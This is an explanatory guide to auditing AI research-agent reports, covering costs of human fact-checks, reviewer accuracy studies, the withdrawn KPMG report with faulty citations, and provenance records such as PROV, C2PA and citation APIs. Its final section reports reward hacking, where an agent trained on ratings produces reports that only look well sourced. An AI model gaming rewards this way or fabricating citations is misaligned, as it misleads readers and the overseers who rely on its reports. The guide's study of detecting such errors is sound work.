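If the session is still open, the reader can ask the agent to list the pages it read but did not cite, what it found on each, and why it left them out. The request should also cover failed searches and pages that did not load. The agent's answer is also generated text and may contain errors or further omissions. If the product provides an activity history, the reader should compare the answer with it, because a complete search log is better evidence than the agent's account of its own work.

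The reader can then open the pages whose titles suggest they contradict the report. In the council's case, the list should include the heating study, and a title that mentions winter heating costs would be reason enough to open it.

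## Deciding which claims people should check, and how many

Automated checkers can't settle important claims, so a person still has to open some of the sources. But few people have time to check all 100 claims in the example report.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

p × c × L > k

Here *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *c* is the chance that the check finds the error, *L* is the loss avoided by finding it, and *k* is the cost of the check.

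Suppose two claims in the council's report each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and a person checking them finds 60% of the errors they look at. The losses in this example are invented. If the claim that classrooms became 2 °C cooler is wrong, the council might lose $2,000 on average, allowing for the chance that it would have painted the roofs anyway. Checking that claim is worth 0.2 × 0.6 × $2,000, or $240. If the number of schools in the trial is wrong, the council might lose $2, so checking it is worth 24 cents. At $5 a check, the council should check only the temperature claim.

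Nobody knows these losses exactly, but they differ so much that a rough guess is often enough. Timing also matters, because the council saves nothing if it finds the error after the painters have left.

### What a check costs

Simple facts take less than a minute to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 162 people judged whether an AI system had correctly extracted details, such as a study's location, from science articles written for the public. People who had the whole article averaged 46 seconds on each judgment they got right.

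More complex answers take a few minutes to check. In *HANSEL* (2026), 14 people verified a web agent's answers using its links and a record of its steps, and took 168 seconds for each one they got right. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), Niwa, Yamada and colleagues hired a professional firm to judge 1,952 claims from chatbot answers, with up to ten web pages for each claim. One judgment took 3.0 minutes and cost $2.50, and three people judged every claim, so each claim cost $7.50. The researchers left out PDFs because long documents would have cost too much to read. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked articles based on data and reached an average of six verdicts in 24 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict.

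Specialist claims take far longer to check. *DeepFact* used over 400 hours to check 944 claims from research reports, or at least 25 minutes per claim, including repeated reviews. Its annotators had to compare claims with the wider scientific literature, and a single difficult claim could take hours.

The calculations below assume that a check takes five minutes at $60 an hour, and so costs $5. Five minutes is slightly more than the three or four measured for ordinary claims, to allow for a reader who has to find the right passage in a long document. The hourly rate is an assumption, though the firm that Niwa and colleagues hired charged about $50.

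### What a random sample can show

A reader who checks ten random claims from the example report may find no errors at all. The first claim has an 80 in 100 chance of being good. If it is, the next has a 79 in 99 chance, and so on:

80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91 ≈ 0.095

The reader will therefore miss all 20 unsupported claims about 9.5% of the time.

Suppose a reader checks 20 random claims from a much longer report and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of this result is (1 − e)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 14%, so the reader can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks approximates this limit, giving 15% here.

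Rare errors require much larger samples. If 2% of the claims in a long report are wrong, a reader needs 149 checks, or about $745 worth, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.951

In a shorter report, the reader has to check fewer claims but a larger share of them. With two errors among 100 claims, the reader would have to check 78.

These figures hold only if the reader never misjudges a claim. If the reader recognizes only 60% of errors, finding none in 20 checks is consistent with an error rate of up to 23%.

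People should save their time for questions that software can't answer. South Africa withdrew its national AI policy after at least six of its 67 academic citations turned out to be fabricated, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. Checking ten citations at random would have missed all six about 36% of the time, but a program could have looked up all 67 cheaply.

### Checking the claims that software flags

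An automated checker can direct a person to the claims most likely to be wrong. The table compares several ways to check the example report, using the average flag counts calculated earlier for the lenient and strict checkers. It assumes that the person always reaches the right verdict.

| Claims checked by a person | Number of checks | Cost | Errors found | Cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
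| Random selection | 18.8 | $94 | 3.8 | $25.00 |
| Lenient checker's flags | 18.8 | $94 | 10.8 | $8.70 |
| Strict checker's flags | 61.6 | $308 | 18.4 | $16.74 |
| All claims | 100 | $500 | 20.0 | $25.00 |

For the same $94, reviewing the lenient checker's flags finds almost three times as many errors as random checks. Reviewing the strict checker's flags instead finds 7.6 more errors for an extra $214, or about $28 each. The extra review is worth the money if an average error would cost the council more than $28. Spending the same $214 on random checks of the claims the lenient checker passed would find only about five more errors.

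Errors cost more to find when they are rare. If only two of the 100 citations were bad, the lenient checker would flag about 11 claims, nearly all of them good. Checking those claims would cost about $50 per error found, compared with $250 for random checks.

Reviewers of scientific papers also seem to benefit from being told where to look. In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students with reviewing experience found an average of 5.6 problems per paper in 96 minutes unaided. With a report from the FactReview software, they found 9.4 in 25 minutes. The 25 minutes don't include the time taken to produce the report, and the software's developers ran the test.

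### Why some unflagged claims need checking

The lenient checker passes about 81 claims in the example report, and about nine of those are unsupported. Someone who reviews only the flagged claims will never see those nine. The checker may also miss the same kind of error every time, such as the omission of a qualifier that appears only in a table heading.

Checking ten random claims that the checker passed would cost $50 and have about a 71% chance of finding at least one error. This is an expensive way to find errors, at about $44 each, but it also shows whether the checker is working. If three of the ten claims are wrong, the person should stop relying on the checker for this report and check more of the claims it passed.

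Ten clean checks are only mildly reassuring, since in a long report they are consistent with an error rate of about 26% among the passed claims. But an organization that uses the same agent and checker every week can combine its results. After 15 similar reports, it would have 150 random checks, which give a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 2% of the passed claims are wrong.

### Starting with the claims that carry the conclusion

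A flag shows that a claim is more likely to be wrong, but not how much an error would matter. In the example, 57% of the claims flagged by the lenient checker are bad, compared with 11% of those it passes, so flagged claims are about five times as likely to be bad. The possible loss can vary much more. An error in the temperature claim would cost the council 1,000 times as much as an error in the number of schools. The council should therefore start by checking the claims its conclusion depends on, whether or not the software flags them.

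Niwa and colleagues found another reason to start with claims that directly answer the user's question. Only a quarter of the claims they studied did so, and the rest were supplementary. When evidence could settle a claim, it contradicted about 22% of each kind. But all six models they tested as checkers judged the direct answers less accurately, so automated checks may be weakest on the claims that matter most. The claims came from older models, so the 22% does not describe current ones.

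A reader can identify the claims a conclusion depends on by imagining each one removed and asking whether the recommendation would still stand. *DeepFact* uses a similar test to rate claims from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (the main conclusion fails without it). Its example division of checks gives 40% to claims rated 5, 35% to those rated 4, 20% to those rated 3 and 5% to those rated 2. For someone with time for 20 checks, that means eight, seven, four and one, respectively.

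Within each level, *DeepFact* picks claims at random, with a higher chance for those that an automated checker flags as doubtful. Suppose a level has ten claims, the checker flags two, and each of those gets three times the usual weight. Each flagged claim then has a 21% chance of being picked first, and each of the others has a 7% chance. This favors likely errors without excluding other claims, but the sample will contain a higher share of errors than the whole report.

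For the example report, a sensible plan would be to check about five claims that the conclusion depends on, every claim the lenient checker flagged, and ten random claims from the rest. Allowing for overlap, that is about 33 checks, which would take less than three hours and cost about $165. A perfect reviewer would find about 12 of the 20 errors.

### How accurate human checkers are

Real reviewers also miss errors, even in their own field. For *DeepFact*, PhD-level specialists wrote questions on subjects in which they had published, and research agents answered with long reports. Each specialist judged claims from three of these reports. The claims included 143 with known answers, and the researchers had planted errors in 120 of those, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing a hidden test, but they judged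 only 60.8% of the 143 claims correctly.

Because most of the test claims contained errors, the score mainly reflects how often the specialists missed them. Judging by the counts, they caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they accepted. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, so the specialists' 60.8% does not show how accurate they would be on an ordinary mix of claims. The task was also harder than comparing a claim with one cited page.

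The specialists then did three rounds of audits, each with a stronger AI agent than the last. In each round, they reviewed the agent's verdicts and reasons where it disagreed with the current answer, and decided whether to change that answer. The researchers told them that both the agent and their own earlier answers could be wrong. Accuracy rose to about 80% after one audit, 86% after two and 90.9% after three.

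The results of the first audit show how the specialists used the agent's help:

| Before the audit | Number of claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Specialist wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Specialist and agent both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted most of the agent's good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones. But when the specialists and the agent had both started out wrong, the audit never led to the right answer. Reviewing an AI's verdicts therefore doesn't replace checking some claims independently.

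The three audits together also took only about half as long as the original review, because the specialists returned only to disputed claims and became faster. However, no comparison group reviewed the same claims again without AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the agents rather than from taking another look.

Help from an AI can also make people worse at finding errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* gave some participants the full article, some the three most relevant passages, and some an explanation written by an AI. About 30% of the answers they checked were wrong. The published averages imply the following catch rates:

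| What people saw | Time per judgment | Wrong answers caught | Time per wrong answer caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 3.5 minutes |
| Relevant passages | 33 seconds | 81% | 2.3 minutes |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 3.5 minutes |

The explanations made each judgment faster, but people missed so many errors that finding each one took as long as it did with the full article. Participants had been told that a different AI would check the answer, but the researchers had asked that AI to justify the answer whether or not it was correct. The agents in *DeepFact* reached their own verdicts, which may explain why they helped. A reviewer should therefore see the relevant passage and, if an AI is involved, its independent verdict instead of a defense of the claim.

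The averages imply that people who saw passages rejected about 16% of the correct answers, compared with 9% for people who had the full article. A reviewer should read more of the source before deleting a claim that a short passage doesn't seem to support.

People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they have checked. In *HANSEL*, showing participants the agent's evidence on interactive web pages cut the time per correct answer from 168 to 130 seconds and raised their confidence from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. But when the agent was wrong, they gave the right answer 68% of the time with the evidence pages and 61% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

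Human mistakes also raise the cost of finding errors. If a reviewer recognizes only 60% of the bad claims they examine, each error found through the lenient checker's flags costs about $14.50 instead of $8.70. Each extra error found through the strict checker's flags costs about $47 instead of $28.

### Fatigue and unfamiliar subjects

People may also become less accurate as they check more claims. In a pilot study for *DeepFact*, reviewers concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse later in the session. The paper gives no figures for this decline, and the reviewers were the project's own staff, so this is weak evidence. Still, reviewing the strict checker's 62 flags would take more than five hours, mostly on false alarms, and someone who has just dismissed ten false alarms may not look closely at the next flag.

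It makes sense to check the most important claims first and divide long reviews into several sessions. An organization can also plant a few known errors among the claims and compare how many the reviewer catches early and late in the review. This takes extra time, and a few planted errors can reveal only a large decline in the share caught.

The *DeepFact* pilot also found that reviewers were slower and less accurate when a report was slightly outside their specialty. For example, a reviewer who studied language model training struggled with a report on retrieval-augmented generation. Second reviewers from a neighboring field often deferred to the first, so their agreement added little. A second opinion is more useful if the reviewer knows the subject and gives a verdict before seeing anyone else's.

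### When the writer saves time and the reader pays

A check can be worth making even if no single reader has a reason to make it. Suppose a report has 200 readers, a claim in it has a 20% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost each reader $2. If a check costs $5 and has a 60% chance of finding an error, it is worth 24 cents to one reader but $48 to all of them together. The writer should therefore check the claim once, but a writer who bears none of the loss saves $5 by skipping the check.

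Readers may not rate writers lower for skipping checks. In Ouyang and Narechania's study, students generally gave the chatbots high satisfaction ratings, including the chatbots with less accurate references.

*Using AI to Write a Review Article* shows how much time a writer can save by not checking facts. The researchers produced three versions of a medical review and recorded the hours spent on each. The version ChatGPT wrote took 118 hours in total, including 10.8 for writing and 27.1 for fact-checking, while the version people wrote without AI took 168. Using ChatGPT therefore saved about 50 hours even with fact-checking, and skipping the checks would have saved another 27. The study covered only one article per method, and ChatGPT has improved since, so the hours may be quite different now.

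Someone who commissions a report can require the writer to have claims checked by a person and to state how many that person checked, how they chose them and how many errors they found. Readers can then work out how high the true error rate could still be.

### KPMG's withdrawn report

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on customer service and AI agents. KPMG later withdrew it. According to The Next Web, UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the *Financial Times* that the report's descriptions of their use of AI were wrong.

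The most detailed analysis of the report is GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*. GPTZero sells tools that detect AI-generated writing and faulty citations, so it benefits from finding such errors, and the article recommends its product. But the article lists every citation with the closest source GPTZero could find, so readers can check its judgments. The objections from the four organizations are independent evidence that the report contained errors.

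GPTZero judged that only five of the 45 citations accurately identified a real source. Another 28 seemed to refer to real sources but had errors such as a wrong title or author, and 12 were too vague to match to a source with confidence. Of the 33 sources it could identify, GPTZero judged that 12 supported the report's claims, seven partly supported them and 14 did not.

In one case, the report described a Japanese railway's use of AI agents and cited a 2019 press release that did not mention AI. In another, it attributed a Swedish start-up's technology to Verbund, an Austrian electricity company that had invested in the start-up.

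The analysis also shows why an auditor should check separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim. Of the 16 citations that GPTZero called hallucinations, six led to a source that supported the claim.

Some of the labels are debatable. GPTZero counted one citation as unsupported because its footnote seemed to be two paragraphs late, and another as only partly supported because the source was of poor quality, which concerns the source's suitability rather than its support for the claim. Changing these two labels would still leave 13 of the 33 sources without support.

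A few checks before publication would probably have exposed the problem. Based on GPTZero's labels, a random sample of five of the 33 identifiable sources would have had a 95% chance of including at least one that did not support its claim. Checking all five would have cost $25, at $5 each. A reviewer who recognized only 60% of unsupported claims would still have had about a 78% chance of finding one.

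GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the claims or sources, which is unconfirmed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* describes the citations as allegedly invented. KPMG told reporters that it was investigating and expects staff to validate content and verify sources. If nobody checked, the firm had a suitable rule but no effective way to enforce it.

Much of the harm fell on other people. The organizations in the report had to correct false statements about themselves. GPTZero found that trade publications, a major Czech newspaper and AI chatbots had repeated claims from the report. Someone who checked one of those claims by searching the web could have found several apparent confirmations that all came from KPMG.

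## Recording where each claim came from

Checking a claim includes finding the passage behind it. GPTZero had to search for the likeliest source of each KPMG citation before it could judge whether the source supported the claim. An agent can save checkers this search by keeping a provenance record, which stores the page, passage and processing steps that produced each claim. The record also provides evidence of whether the agent used the source it cites.

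### What a record should hold

The table shows a record for the claim about classroom temperatures in the council's report. The details are again invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Address | The Port Alder trial report, on the town's website |
| Retrieved | 3 November 2026, 14:06 UTC |
| Saved copy | File 41, with a hash beginning 9f3c |
| Search | "white roof school temperature trial", third result |
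| Passage | Page 14, in a table headed "Top-floor classrooms": "Mean reduction after painting: 2.0 °C" |
| Step 1, searcher's summary | Top-floor classrooms were 2.0 °C cooler on average after painting. |
| Step 2, researcher's note | Classrooms were 2 °C cooler on average after painting. |
| Step 3, final report | The Port Alder trial report found that classrooms were on average 2 °C cooler after painting. |

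A checker can see in seconds that the passage covers only the top floor. The steps also show that the researcher model introduced the error when it shortened the summary, so a better searcher would not have prevented it.

The retrieval time and saved copy matter because pages change. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file changes the string. If the town later replaces its report, an auditor who obtains an old copy can use the hash to confirm that it is the version the agent read. The hash can't recreate a lost page, so it is a poor substitute for a saved copy.

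The software that runs the agent should record each step as it happens. A model that fills in the record afterwards may name a plausible source instead of the real one, as happened with the handbook on white paint. Timing can expose such cases. If the agent drafted the sentence about sunlight before it first opened the handbook, the figure in the draft came from somewhere else.

Records of individual claims can't reveal omissions. No claim came from the heating study, for example, so it has no record. A developer should therefore also keep a log of the whole run, including every search, opened page and failed request.

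### Describing derivations with PROV

Developers don't have to invent a format for these records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes the history of anything in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the council's case, the entities include the trial report and the note, and the activities include searching and summarizing. An "agent" here is any person, organization or program that bears responsibility. Part of the record above looks like this in the standard's notation:

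```
entity(trial_report)
entity(summary)
entity(note)
activity(write_note)
used(write_note, summary)
wasGeneratedBy(note, write_note)
wasDerivedFrom(summary, trial_report)
wasDerivedFrom(note, summary)
```

The line beginning "used" means the researcher model had the summary when it wrote the note. The last line means the summary also affected the note, which is a stronger claim. W3C warns that use does not prove derivation, and gives the example of a painter who mixes a color but never puts it on the canvas. An agent can likewise open a page and then write from memory.

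PROV does not specify how to establish that one thing came from another. A developer could list every page the agent opened as a source for every sentence and still produce a correctly formatted record. Finding out whether a page influenced a sentence requires an experiment like the one by Abbas and colleagues.

The standard has separate labels for quotations, revisions and primary sources. It can also describe who made the provenance record and when, which is useful if the company that wrote a report also wrote its provenance. It has no built-in field for whether a source supports a claim, though developers can add their own fields.

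PROV's ideas have spread beyond the web. The International Virtual Observatory Alliance's data model (IVOA, 2019) uses PROV's basic relations to trace astronomical data. Programmers can create PROV records with a Python library documented in *The PROV Data Model*.

### Signed histories

Anyone who can edit a PROV record can also falsify it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) addresses this with a standard for signed histories. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, software collects statements about a file and signs them with the signer's digital credential, producing a signed package called a manifest.

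A valid signature shows that the holder of the credential signed the record and that nobody has altered the record or the file since, but not that the record is true. C2PA covers only whether provenance data is valid, not whether it is good or bad. If the company behind the council's agent signed the report, the signature would be valid even though the 2 °C figure is wrong.

The signature could still help the council in a dispute, because the company could not secretly alter the council's copy after the error was discovered. But the record may contain little useful information. C2PA (2025) says its specifications do not define how companies implement them, so a validly signed report need not list the agent's searches or passages.

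C2PA began with media files and was slow to cover text. Its implementation guidance gave text as an example of a format that could not hold a manifest, which meant storing the manifest in a separate repository. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the specification, appeared in January 2026 and extended embedding to plain text. The software company Encypher maintains a free program for this and sells related services. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes three methods in the later version 2.4:

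- A web page can carry the manifest, or a link to it, in the part of its code that browsers don't display.
- Source code and similar files can carry it in a comment.
- Plain text can carry it as a string of invisible characters at the end.

The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally choose a particular form of the character before them. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has 256 of them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so a program can write any manifest as a string of selectors, one for each byte. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, almost all selectors take four bytes, so the manifest becomes nearly four times as large. The string survives when someone copies the whole text, but is lost when they copy only a paragraph from the middle.

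Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that this method breaks Unicode's rules for using variation selectors, though they concede that it is unlikely to disrupt searching or text display. They raised the matter with Unicode's technical committee. They suggest that one motive may be the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way.

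The C2PA specification reserves the invisible characters for cases where no other method is feasible, according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for another program that implements them. Anyone who wants to sign a research report can avoid the problem by publishing it as a web page or PDF.

C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard. That figure covers photos, video and other media, so it doesn't show how many organizations sign text.

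### Saved copies and links to a passage

Public web archives can supply the saved copy. Auditors already use the Wayback Machine to tell dead links from invented ones, and an agent could use it to save each page as it reads. An archived copy shows what the website sent to the archive at a stated time, but the website may have sent the agent something else. Pages that block automated visitors or require payment may never reach the archive.

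A link can also lead straight to a passage by including a few of its words, which the browser scrolls to and highlights. The main browsers support such links, and they are easy to produce. But if the passage changes, the reader sees the top of the page with nothing highlighted.

### Interfaces that return exact locations

AI companies can build part of the record into their models' output. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that lets a developer give Claude a set of documents and get an answer whose claims are accompanied by passages from them. Anthropic's software splits each document into sentences. Claude marks the sentences it is citing, and the software copies their text and adds the location, which is a range of characters for plain text and a range of pages for a PDF.

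Because the software copies the passage from the document, the model can't invent a quotation. Anthropic describes the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". A valid pointer can still lead to a passage that doesn't support the claim, and the model may have written the claim from memory. Some values may also have no citation, and Anthropic tells developers to check for missing ones.

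If the software splits the Port Alder report into sentences, the passage it returns might contain "2.0 °C" without the heading "Top-floor classrooms". A developer can prevent this by dividing the document by hand and keeping each table with its heading, since the software doesn't split hand-made blocks any further. Scanned PDFs without extractable text can't be cited.

Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists what a developer receives from Claude's web search, including the search query, each result's address and title, and at most 150 characters of cited text. In its example, Claude states that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The cited text confirms the date but breaks off before mentioning Petoskey, so a reader would have to open the page to check the town.

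Anthropic encrypts the fuller page content that it returns with each result. Developers can't read this content, though they can send it back so that Claude can continue the conversation. To save a readable copy, they must fetch the page separately, and may get a different version.

The search tool returns an error code when a search fails and an empty list when a search succeeds but matches nothing. An auditor could use this difference to tell whether "no evidence of higher heating costs was found" describes a search that worked or one that failed. When Claude filters results by running code, though, developers can choose to leave the search results out of the response, and would then lose this part of the record.

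All of Anthropic's active models support document citations, and developers can also use them through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Spring AI's *Class Citation* shows that at least one outside framework supports the same location types. But document citations don't work in Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, where web search also comes without citations. A developer who builds a research agent there has to record the source passages some other way.

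### What research agents record

Early research machines kept better records than many current ones do. Ding and colleagues describe the "Robot Scientist" of the 2000s, a laboratory system that tested hypotheses about yeast genes and logged each hypothesis and its provenance in machine-readable form. Of the 24 systems in their survey, 20 had public code, but only nine had released execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run. Most of these systems run experiments instead of writing reports from web pages, so the figures are only a rough guide to deep-research products. Ding and colleagues cite ScientistOne, from 2026, as a system that moves toward explicit records of evidence.

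Some report-writing agents now keep structured notes. In MS-Agent, each note has an identifier, a summary, any contradicting evidence, and a list of source addresses with a quality rating. This is close to the record in the table above. However, Hirsch and colleagues found that MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cite the identifiers of internal notes instead of the sources. Readers can't open those notes, so they can't trace the claim to its source even though the agent recorded it.

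### Finding the component that made the error

With a full log, an auditor can find where a claim went wrong. In the tests by Hirsch and colleagues, GPT-5 mini acts as the judge. It takes a sentence from one component of a system and looks for supporting passages in the material that component received. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, the component has made an error. If they do, the judge sets aside any passages that had no citation and tests the sentence again. Finally, it checks whether the sentence includes the citations attached to the passages it depends on.

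A sentence can fail in four ways. The examples are invented.

| Error type | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The input does not fully support the sentence | "Top-floor classrooms" becomes "classrooms" |
| Uncited input reliance | The sentence depends on input that had no citation | The report repeats an uncited remark about paint prices |
| Uncited output | The input had a citation, but the sentence has none | The writer drops the citation to the trial |
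| Insufficient citations | The sentence has a citation but lacks another it needs | A payback time combines the trial's savings with BrightCoat's price, but cites only the trial |

In one real case, a sentence in a report stated that the consulting firm PwC had announced a $1 billion investment in AI, equal to about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release gives the $1 billion but not the percentage, which came from two other documents. A checker with only the report might have called the percentage a fabrication, but the log showed that it had a source and was only missing a citation.

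Logs also make some other checks more reliable. The researchers took the text of each cited page from the log instead of fetching it again, so blocked and changed pages could not distort the results. They also discarded citations to any address the system had never retrieved. An auditor without a log has to use archives to guess whether the system retrieved an address.

The researchers applied the tests to AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, using 20 research tasks. TrajectoryKit uses one small open model for every role. The table shows the share of sampled items with an error.

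| Component's output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Research plan | 22.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter drafts | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's output | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Components that handled one page at a time made the fewest errors. Combining pages may make the task harder, since a model then has to track which fact came from which page. But the comparison is not controlled. AI-Q's summaries of several pages come from an outside search service, while the one-page summaries come from other models. The test was also easier for the excerpts, because they are copied word for word and automatically take their page's citation.

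### Who gets the blame

A component can make many errors that never reach the reader. To trace the errors that do, Hirsch and colleagues start with a faulty sentence in the final report and check whether the component that wrote it made an error. If it did, they attribute the faulty sentence to that component. Otherwise, they follow the supporting passages back to the component that produced them and repeat the check.

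In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports were attributed to the orchestrator, which assembles the report. Only 14.8% were attributed to the researcher, although 70.8% of its sampled sentences contained errors. The published figures imply about 236 final errors, 200 of them from the orchestrator. About 30% of those 200 were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of final errors were attributed to the orchestrator and the rest to the model that drafts chapters.

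The method probably attributes too many errors to the last component, because it searches backward and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator, even though restoring the citation would still leave an invented figure. The method also attributes an error to the orchestrator when it repeats an uncited note, even if the researcher should have supplied the citation. The 84.7% therefore doesn't mean that a perfect orchestrator would remove 84.7% of the errors.

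The researchers compared the automated verdicts with human ones on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two graduate students judged each sentence independently, and a third settled any disagreement. The first two agreed well (0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The automated verdict matched the final human label for 38 of the 50 sentences (76%).

With so few sentences, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 63% and 86%. The comparison also included no sentences from the other two systems. However, finding the responsible component mainly requires judging whether there was an error at all, which may be easier than choosing among six labels, as the students did. Tracing an error back through several components requires several correct judgments, so attributing it to an early component is less certain.

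Each human check of this kind took about ten minutes, twice the five minutes assumed earlier for an ordinary claim, because the annotator had to read everything the component had received.

### Two repairs

Based on the error rates, Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's error-prone notes with the excerpts from the pages those notes cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use uncited information.

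| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Among claims that need a citation, citation recall is the share that their cited sources support. Citation precision measures whether each citation is relevant to its claim. Both repairs raised recall by about five percentage points and left report quality almost unchanged.

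Each recall score has a standard error of three to four points, so a rise of five could easily be due to chance, though the researchers call the gains substantial. The 6.5-point rise in precision from using excerpts is stronger evidence. Since all three versions answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would show more clearly whether the gains are real. The added instruction is easy enough to try anyway.

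After that change, the orchestrator's share of the final errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and the researcher's rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. The researcher's share grows whenever the orchestrator makes fewer errors, so the rise doesn't mean that the researcher got worse.

### Auditing runs without the developer's logs

Most users of commercial agents can't get a full log. Zhan and colleagues reconstructed logs from what each product displays on its website while it works. They tested five commercial agents and one open agent from Salesforce on 100 tasks chosen to provoke errors. Software organized each displayed history into rounds of planning, searching and summarizing, and the researchers checked the result by hand against the original page.

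The researchers sorted errors into four categories. Grounding errors are the fabrications and misattributions described earlier. Noise-induced errors are failures to use relevant evidence, also described earlier. Intent errors occur when the agent's plan ignores or misreads part of the request. Propagation errors occur when the agent bases a planned step on an earlier falsehood.

A report's citations can't reveal intent errors. If the council had asked about schools in a cold climate and the agent never searched for any, every citation could still be sound. The share of requirements that the agents failed to pursue ranged from 4% for OpenAI's agent to 28% for Salesforce's. Propagation errors were rare, at 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps.

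The researchers nevertheless identify the spread of early errors as an important cause of failure. They linked errors into chains, and in Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run. This suggests that checking an agent's early findings could prevent later mistakes. But software made these links by judging whether a later claim follows from an earlier false one. The agent may have reached the later claim another way, so the links have the same weakness as a PROV record that treats use as derivation.

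They also found that agents relied mostly on evidence from their early searches and tended to overlook information that appeared in few places. When the researchers grouped similar passages, the agents ignored 83.6% of small groups and 74.4% of large ones, even among highly relevant groups. This suggests that an agent might be more likely to overlook a lone study on heating costs, but a group counted as used if the agent used any passage in it, so large groups would be ignored less often even if the agent chose passages at random.

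Two annotators checked the method on 20 other runs, which contained about 8,800 claims, planned steps and parts of requests, and agreed closely, scoring 0.83. The researchers then used the annotators' labels to improve their software over three rounds, until it reached the best level on their scale. Because they improved and assessed the software on the same runs, it may be less accurate on new ones.

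Such an audit can only cover what a company chooses to display. Grok's website doesn't show the model's planning, so the researchers could not test Grok for intent or propagation errors. Even a detailed history may leave out steps, and an outsider has no way to tell.

### Copyright, privacy and cost

A complete record may contain copies of hundreds of pages that belong to other people, and publishing them with a report could infringe copyright, especially if the pages were behind a paywall. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing only the address, retrieval time, hash and a short passage for each claim, and keeping the full copies for auditors. Even private copies may need permission, depending on the country and the publisher's terms.

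The record can also expose the user. A list of searches could reveal that a council plans to close a school or that a patient fears a particular disease, and someone who deletes a report may not realize that the log still exists. C2PA's specification includes rules for redacting statements from a manifest, so someone could share part of a history. Companies that promise to keep no customer data face a more direct conflict, since an auditor can't inspect what they have deleted.

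Storing the pages an agent reads and citing passages from them both cost very little compared with the $5 assumed earlier for one human check. The text of 100 pages, at 50,000 characters each, takes up about five megabytes, far less than a short video. Anthropic's document citations slightly increase the input text that developers pay for, but they aren't charged for the quoted passages as output.

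Interpreting the logs may take more work than keeping them. Hirsch and colleagues had to write a separate program for each of their three systems, because each recorded its work differently. A shared format such as PROV would remove some of this programming. Until then, a developer who can keep only a little should start with the exact passage and the text around it, including any table heading.

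## Training agents to write reports that can be checked

Checks and provenance records catch errors after an agent has made them. A developer can also train the agent to make fewer errors, or to write claims that are easier to check. But training reinforces whatever behavior is rewarded, and a report that only looks well sourced may receive as high a reward as one that is well sourced.

### What developers reward

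In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rewards each attempt, and training makes highly rewarded behavior more common. This works best when a program can score the result. Ding and colleagues give the example of FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs for mathematical problems and an evaluator runs and scores each one. For short factual questions, software can compare the model's answer with a known one. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) points out that long reports have no such reference answers. Developers therefore often use ratings from people or from a judge model.

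*O-Researcher* (2026) describes an agent whose reward combined report quality, tool use and correct formatting. The agent's responses grew steadily longer during training. The researchers take this as a sign of more detailed reports, but a judge that preferred long reports would have produced the same trend.

Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Citations seem easy to exploit this way, because a rater who doesn't open the sources can't tell a real reference from an invented one. In Li and Aral's experiment, broken links raised trust as much as working ones.

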